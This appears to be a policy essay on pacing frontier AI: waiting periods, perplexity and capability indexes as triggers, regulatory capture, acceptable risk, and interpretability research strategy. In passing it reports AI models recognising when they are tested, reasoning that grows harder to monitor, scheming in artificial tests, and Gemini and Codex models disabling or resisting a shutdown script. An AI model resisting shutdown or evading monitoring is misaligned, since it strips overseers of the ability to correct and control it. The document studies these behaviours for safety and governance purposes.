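Critics have mostly attacked the length of the waiting period. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The effect is small because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. In his September essay, Amodei had hoped for a delay of a year or two. The reasoning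 about the previous model doesn't depend on the speculative forecast behind these estimates.

Häggström calls the 14-day offer inadequate and wants AI development to stop. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, which is longer than the US lead over China and so would probably require an international agreement. If Lifland is right, a better test of when to start the wait would not help much.

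### How to measure "much stronger"

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed comparing developers by how well their models predict text after pretraining, a measure that could serve as a trigger (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A model that always gives the correct next token a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely options. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, also called the loss, which is about 0.69 here. Lower values of both mean better predictions.

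Pachocki expects new transformative abilities to appear at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. Under the proposal, developers would agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not cross them until they had reached a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring AI.

Anthropic replied on December 4 with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which published the company's loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But Kaplan sees three drawbacks to basing a limit on loss. According to a summary by the Japanese site oaoage, *Anthropic の研究* (2026), loss doesn't capture gains from reinforcement learning, developers can shift the measured loss through choices in training and measurement, and a limit could push developers toward reinforcement learning, which may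 be more dangerous.

Figures from Kaplan's paper illustrate the first drawback. AECI is an index of a model's general capability.

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.88 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher on the index. Loss alone would therefore be a poor trigger for the wait.

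An index of finished models would catch these gains, but the rule would also have to specify which earlier model to compare with. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet scored 130, 133 and 140, with nearly the same loss. If a company had to wait only when a new model gained at least 8 points over the one just before it, neither update would trigger a wait, although together they gained 10 points. Comparing each new model with the last one that triggered a wait would close this loophole.

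Comparing losses between companies is harder. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens than OpenAI's, which lowers their loss per token. If two models predict a passage equally well, but one divides it into 130 tokens and the other into 180, their losses per token might be 0.90 and 0.65. The second would already be past Pachocki's window. Measuring loss per character would avoid this. Each company also measures loss on its own private code, so for now only the trends are comparable.

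Any fixed step in loss could also become outdated quickly. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. A drop of 0.02 takes 11 months at the old rate and about seven weeks at the new one. If each drop of that size triggered a 60-day wait, the next wait would now begin before the previous one ended.

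Attaching a limit to loss would also give developers a reason to make it look worse. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give an extreme example. A model that gives no probability to any word containing the letter Z could be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite. An auditor would notice that trick but might miss a subtler one, and some changes in training methods could raise perplexity without any intention to cheat. Campbell's law predicts that a limit would encourage deliberate distortion, which researchers had little reason to attempt while they used loss only to guide their own work.

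Pachocki conceded that perplexity is detached from evaluations anyone can act on. Larsen and colleagues still support a perplexity limit, because they think AI progress should slow down immediately and an imperfect limit would help. They reply to Pachocki that the detachment matters only for deciding when to slow down, which they have already decided. Their reply makes sense for a general slowdown but doesn't help with the wait, which needs a test that can distinguish one new model from another.

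Kaplan instead proposes measuring general capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. The last is the most relevant to the wait, which is meant to stop AI from accelerating its own development. A model could get much better at medicine without speeding up AI research.

It is also the hardest to verify. METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times. That is close to the doubling in Anthropic's threshold for automated research, although the two may not measure the same thing. But as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations. If a legal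 wait depended on such an estimate, a regulator would need access to the redacted evidence.

### Rules that help the companies that propose them

Safety rules can protect large companies from competition. A testing program that costs $20 million a year would take 0.2% of revenue at a company that earns $10 billion and 20% at one that earns $100 million. California tries to avoid this by reserving its heaviest duties for large developers.

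Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, raises a different objection to Amodei's September proposals, asking whether the industry should regulate itself at all. Anthropic was winning the race at the time and preparing to sell shares to the public. Amodei admitted in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that Anthropic's support for regulation had led to accusations of regulatory capture, in which companies turn regulation to their own advantage. Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the November proposals got a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic.

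How far the objection applies depends on the rule. A required wait before using models that advance the frontier would mainly affect the leading companies, while a smaller competitor that is catching up could use its new model immediately. Giving an agency the power to block training is more likely to protect incumbents. Parekh compares this power to a license to train, and an established company would probably find it easier to satisfy the agency. The agency might also have to learn from the companies it regulates what good safeguards look like.

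Other parts of Amodei's plan are less convenient for Anthropic. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him arguing that states should be free to pass stricter laws in most areas and that following the rules shouldn't protect a company from lawsuits. A company that only wanted protection from competitors would have little reason to ask for either.

On the day Amodei's essay appeared, OpenAI's leaders also called for shared limits on AI's capabilities, but Parekh notes that they named no government role or means of enforcement. Karpf's objection is much stronger if companies set the limits and judge for themselves whether they have stayed within them.

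### Who should choose the acceptable risk

A test can help estimate the probability of a disaster. But even an unbiased agency with perfect tests would still have to decide how much risk people should bear for the benefits of AI, and whether a company may impose that risk on people who don't use its products.

SB 53 defines a catastrophe as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage, but it does not set how likely a catastrophe has to be before a developer must stop. One company could accept a 1% chance each year and another a 0.01% chance, and both could comply by publishing their frameworks and following them.

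Martino Lena gives the example of Astra, which OpenAI released despite finding that the model's reasoning had become harder to monitor, relying mainly on its alignment for safety. More tests could measure how often monitoring fails, but not whether that rate is acceptable. Martino Lena therefore wants the AI Office to publish a list of the points in a model's lifecycle where developers make such choices. Developers would have to explain their choices at each point, so that outsiders could compare and challenge them.

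Leicht expects people to disagree about the results too. If a model schemes in an artificial test, people who want regulation may see a dangerous ability, while opponents may reply that the testers set the model up to misbehave. Leicht would like evaluations to lead to clear recommendations, from unrestricted release to no release, and accepts that someone would have to add value judgments to the data. A neutral body could make those judgments instead of the testers, who might otherwise look like campaigners.

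Governments already decide how much risk to accept from other dangers. British safety regulators have long considered it intolerable for an industrial site to expose a member of the public to a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000. A legislature could set a similar limit for AI and let an agency choose the tests, which would need to change more often than the law. Evaluators can't yet measure the risk from an AI model nearly that precisely, so when the evidence is unclear, the agency would often have to decide whether it would rather risk treating a dangerous model as safe or a safe model as dangerous.

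## The case for measuring before a decision is known

A legislature that wants to limit the risk from AI needs tests that don't exist yet. Some of the science behind those tests may come from people who have no interest in the legislature's problem. If researchers measured only what somebody was already prepared to act on, they might never do that science.

How much this counts against decision-first design depends on why researchers are measuring. They may be exploring for something they can't yet describe, repeating a measurement to track how fast something is changing, or using a result to justify releasing a model, restricting it or passing a law.

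| Activity | What to settle beforehand | What a result can support |
|---|---|---|
| Exploring | A budget and a date to stop | A new hypothesis or a better test |
| Tracking a trend | A method that stays comparable over time | A forecast, or a choice about when to prepare |
| Justifying an action | The options, and the result that would change the choice | The action itself |

### Discoveries with no foreseeable use

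Neel Nanda's interpretability team at Google DeepMind published *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) after a disappointing experience with sparse autoencoders. The team gave up trying to work out the complete mechanism of a neural network. It advised researchers to choose a goal that matters for safety, then a practical task on today's models that tracks progress toward it.

Richard Ngo objected in the discussion below the post. Ngo expects planning research around its eventual impact to steer people away from important science, which often comes from open-ended curiosity. Newton could hardly have predicted how mechanics would change the world, and certainly not before inventing it. Ngo was harsher about capability evaluations, frightening demonstrations and safety cases, and thought most of the field was really trying to write a persuasive memo for politicians.

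Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, replied that the vast majority of progress comes from limited improvements, which can greatly reduce the risk even if none of them solves the whole problem. Ngo answered that such work helps only with luck, because people who don't understand a system in a principled way can easily make things worse. Shah accepted that any project might do harm but thought the combined effect was clearly good, and neither had data that could settle the disagreement.

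Another participant pointed out that curiosity had also driven much of the AI progress that everyone was now worried about. Ngo answered that early AI researchers had tried to understand thinking, but the field put this aside to pursue more legible metrics. He admitted that it is easy to fit such a story to events afterward. If it is right, AI is an example of a field turning to scores that are easy to improve. But those scores were still informative, since the models that did well on them really were becoming more capable.

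Chris Potts of Stanford makes a similar historical argument in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, recalling that people once mocked neural networks as a dead end. Such examples show that valuable work can look useless, but they don't establish how much undirected work to fund, because nobody keeps a list of the equally promising ideas that led nowhere.

Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 provides better evidence. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda explains how Anthropic's researchers suppressed the model's recognition of tests. They compared its internal activity on a prompt about being in a test with its activity on a prompt about talking to a real user, and subtracted the difference. Jack Lindsey's team did this work. The team usually starts from a puzzling behavior, tries whatever seems interesting, and uses practical tasks mainly to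 check a finding at the end. Nanda and colleagues consider the team unusually successful, but they attribute this to its judgment and its choice of little-explored problems, and doubt that most researchers can rely on either.

Ngo's objection is therefore a good reason not to require people who are exploring to specify a decision, but a much weaker reason not to ask them for evidence. Google DeepMind's team accepts a very modest practical task as evidence, such as predicting the effect of a change to the model and then checking the prediction.

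Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, thinks researchers can discipline their work without having a practical use in mind. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Gao proposes metrics so strict that every existing method scores zero on them. One such test replaces a model's real activity with the activity that an explanation predicts, and checks whether the model still works as well. Researchers have to use weaker versions for now, and Gao concedes that they have little reason to move to stricter ones, which would make their results look less impressive. The strong form of the decision-first thesis blames this incentive for drift.

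Gao hopes the field will learn to reward rigor, and reports some progress. In 2022, researchers needed more than two dozen of a model's attention heads, each with 64 channels, to explain one simple behavior. Gao's team has since explained behaviors of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, using a somewhat stricter test. However, the team trained its models to be easy to understand, so the comparison isn't exact.

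One commenter replied to Gao that full understanding is unattainable, because no person can hold all the detail an AI system contains. The commenter still wanted some people to pursue it, since what they learn is more likely to apply to very different future systems.

### Practical tasks can mislead too

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026), a blog post, argues that the practical approach to interpretability wrongly combines two kinds of success, which are learning how a model works and improving a number such as the rate at which a monitor catches deception. Looking inside a model takes extra effort, but the practical approach compares the results with those of simpler methods that don't require it. Projects then survive if they beat the simpler methods, whether or not anyone learned anything.

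The post's example is Anthropic's natural language autoencoders, which translate a model's internal activity into ordinary text. Anthropic acknowledged that nobody can tell which part of the activity led to which part of the text, and that the text might describe something that isn't there. This is a serious limitation, since a company using the tool as a monitor could be reading invented thoughts, but the post doesn't show that optimizing for a metric caused it. A team with a decision to make could also measure the problem by running the tool on models whose hidden goals the team already knows.

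Tasks meant to test understanding can also have shortcuts. Nanda and colleagues praise an experiment in which some researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal and others tried to find it. The investigators could search the training data, which included a small share of obviously suspicious documents. Some of their solutions amounted to a clever text search, which might not work on a model whose goal had developed naturally.

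Google DeepMind's advice to keep checking a task against the real goal is hard to follow when the goal concerns future models, because there is no true answer to compare with. Researchers could keep a second task that nobody tries to improve performance on, and be suspicious of progress on the first task if it doesn't carry over to the second.

A practical task also isn't the same as a decision. "Catch more deception" has no natural end, so researchers can keep improving their results indefinitely. A team choosing between two monitors could instead agree to adopt the more complicated one only if it catches at least 10 percentage points more deception with the same number of false alarms. Once it does, the team has less reason to improve it further. This works best when the team itself has to use the monitor, since Campbell's law suggests that a vendor would start training its monitor to hit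 the 10-point margin.

### Measures that serve many decisions

Some measurements are useful because they were not designed for one purpose. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combined nearly 40 benchmarks when it was released, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* lists tracking trends over longer periods as one use of the index. Single benchmarks track these trends poorly because models eventually answer nearly every question correctly.

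The index uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that places models and benchmarks on one scale. In a simple version:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply scores rise with capability. If a is 0.1, a model with a capability of 150 should score about 62% on a benchmark of difficulty 145 and 18% on one of difficulty 165. Because the method estimates every C and D together, it can compare models that have no benchmarks in common.

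METR's time horizon uses more familiar units, minutes and hours. METR measures how long skilled people take to do each task in a set, then finds the task length at which an AI agent succeeds half the time. If an agent completes 80% of the 15-minute tasks, 50% of the two-hour tasks and 10% of the day-long tasks, its time horizon is two hours. A hospital that needs 99% reliability can't use that number directly, but it can still use the trend in time horizons to plan.

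Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that growth in the best ECI score sped up by 90% in April 2024. Growth in the time horizon sped up by 40% that October. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) later found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four capability metrics, which no test of a single model could have revealed.

A trend is most useful for deciding when to prepare. Suppose a developer's best model has an index score of 150, and the developer expects to need new safeguards at 160. If scores rise by 10 points a year, the developer has a year to build them, but if scores rise by 19 points a year, it has a little over six months, which is too short if the safeguards take nine months to build.

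Whether progress appears to accelerate can depend on the scale used to measure it. Gregory Lewis argues in *General capability* (2026) that the intervals on indexes like the ECI come from modeling assumptions, much as a rise in IQ from 85 to 100 isn't really the same increase as one from 115 to 130. Suppose three yearly models score 100, 110 and 120. Stretching the top of the scale could change these scores to 100, 110 and 130. The ranking would be the same, but progress would appear to have doubled in the second year. In 2024, progress sped up by a factor of 1.9 on the ECI and 1.4 on the time horizon, so a rule that triggers when progress doubles would have come close to triggering on the first measure but not the second.

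Anthropic has a rule of this kind, since a doubling in the pace of AI progress is one way to meet its AI research threshold. It also has its own version of the ECI, called AECI, which covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, according to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of online notes. According to the same notes, Anthropic looks for acceleration by fitting two straight lines to the scores over time and comparing their slopes.

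On November 10, 2026, Anthropic announced in a financial filing that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company as basing this on expected future models and "our overall rate of progress", rather than on its observations of current models. The day before, the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 had concluded that the model itself probably did not meet the threshold.

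This is the best example of a trend informing a formal decision, although the quoted passage doesn't name AECI or any other measure. The practical effect is less clear, because Anthropic's commitments to delay also depend on its competitors. Twenty days after the filing, Anthropic did delay a training run, but it didn't cite the threshold.

The time horizon has informed outside review. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) examined part of Anthropic's February Risk Report, which relied substantially on private tests and internal monitoring. METR cited its own published time-horizon estimates, which readers could check. Trends have also affected what Anthropic asks of governments. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* argues that transparency laws alone are no longer enough because progress has become too fast.

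None of these cases shows that a general index is enough to justify releasing or blocking a particular model. But the ECI is evidence against the strong thesis, because it has improved without being tied to a specific decision. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a change that gives the index better-justified estimates of uncertainty.

### Harms that nobody listed

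A decision rule can cover only the problems its writers thought of. Suppose Anthropic had agreed to release Sonnet 4.5 if it misbehaved in fewer than 1% of tests. The measured rate of 0% would have satisfied the rule, and nobody would have had to ask why the rate was so low. Researchers had predicted for years that models would recognize when they were being tested, but according to Nanda and colleagues there was almost no sign of this before 2025, so someone writing a rule in 2024 could easily have ignored the possibility.

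Exploring an alarming result can also make it less alarming. Nanda's team gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a series of math problems and warned the model that it would be shut down partway through. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script. Its written reasoning suggested it was confused about whether to finish the problems or allow the shutdown, and when the team told it shutdown took absolute priority, it always complied. This explanation may not hold for every model, since another group found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with that instruction.

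Whether the confusion matters depends on the decision. A developer looking for a fix learns that clearer instructions may be enough. A power company considering whether to use the model has less reason to be reassured, because a confused system that disables its off switch is still dangerous.

Stating a decision in advance still allows people to look further, but the required tests could use up all the time and money. A developer can reduce this risk by reserving some hours for reading transcripts without a checklist and by letting reviewers stop a release for a reason nobody listed beforehand.

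Developers should accept an unplanned finding more readily as a reason for caution than as a reason for release. If a dangerous model has a 5% chance of looking safe on any one measure, and testers try 20 independent measures, it has a 64% chance of looking safe on at least one. A developer that wants to rely on such a result should first set a passing mark, then repeat the measurement on new data.

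### How long to keep exploring

Google DeepMind's team aims to explore for two weeks, then looks for a task that could show whether a finding is real and useful. Researchers can choose the task after seeing what they found. If they can't find a suitable task, the team recommends extending the exploration at most once.

A calculation shows when such a limit makes sense. Suppose a new line of research has a 10% chance of being fruitful, and each two-week round has a 50% chance of revealing a fruitful line. A success is worth 200 and a round costs 4. The first round has a 5% chance of success, so it is worth 10 on average. After one failure, the next round is worth about 5.3. After two failures, another round is worth only about 2.7, which is less than it costs, so the researchers should stop.

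If a success is worth 1,000, they should continue for four rounds. Much of the argument between Ngo and the practical camp is about how much a success is worth. Someone who thinks a few discoveries are worth far more than all the others should tolerate many more failures. Nanda and colleagues concede that basic science may produce such rare, very valuable discoveries, and want some of the field to pursue it. They still think the typical interpretability researcher should become more practical, because too many already prefer curiosity-driven work. Dangerous-capability testing may have too little curiosity-driven work, since company frameworks already prescribe much of the testing.

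Researchers who can't name one decision can often name a group of related ones. A virology benchmark, for example, might help a developer decide when to build filters and who should get access. "Informing policy" is too vague, but a group of decisions is specific enough if the researchers can describe two possible scores that would lead someone to choose differently.

An exploratory test is probably not worth continuing if its results change when researchers repeat it, if hypotheses based on it keep failing on new models, or if a measure that is easier to run already predicts its scores. The lack of a practical task is a weaker sign. One participant in the discussion of Google DeepMind's post would let a project continue without one if its researchers could explain why a task is so hard to find and why they still expect to learn something. That standard is demanding, but it would be easy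 to abuse if the researchers judged for themselves whether they had met it.
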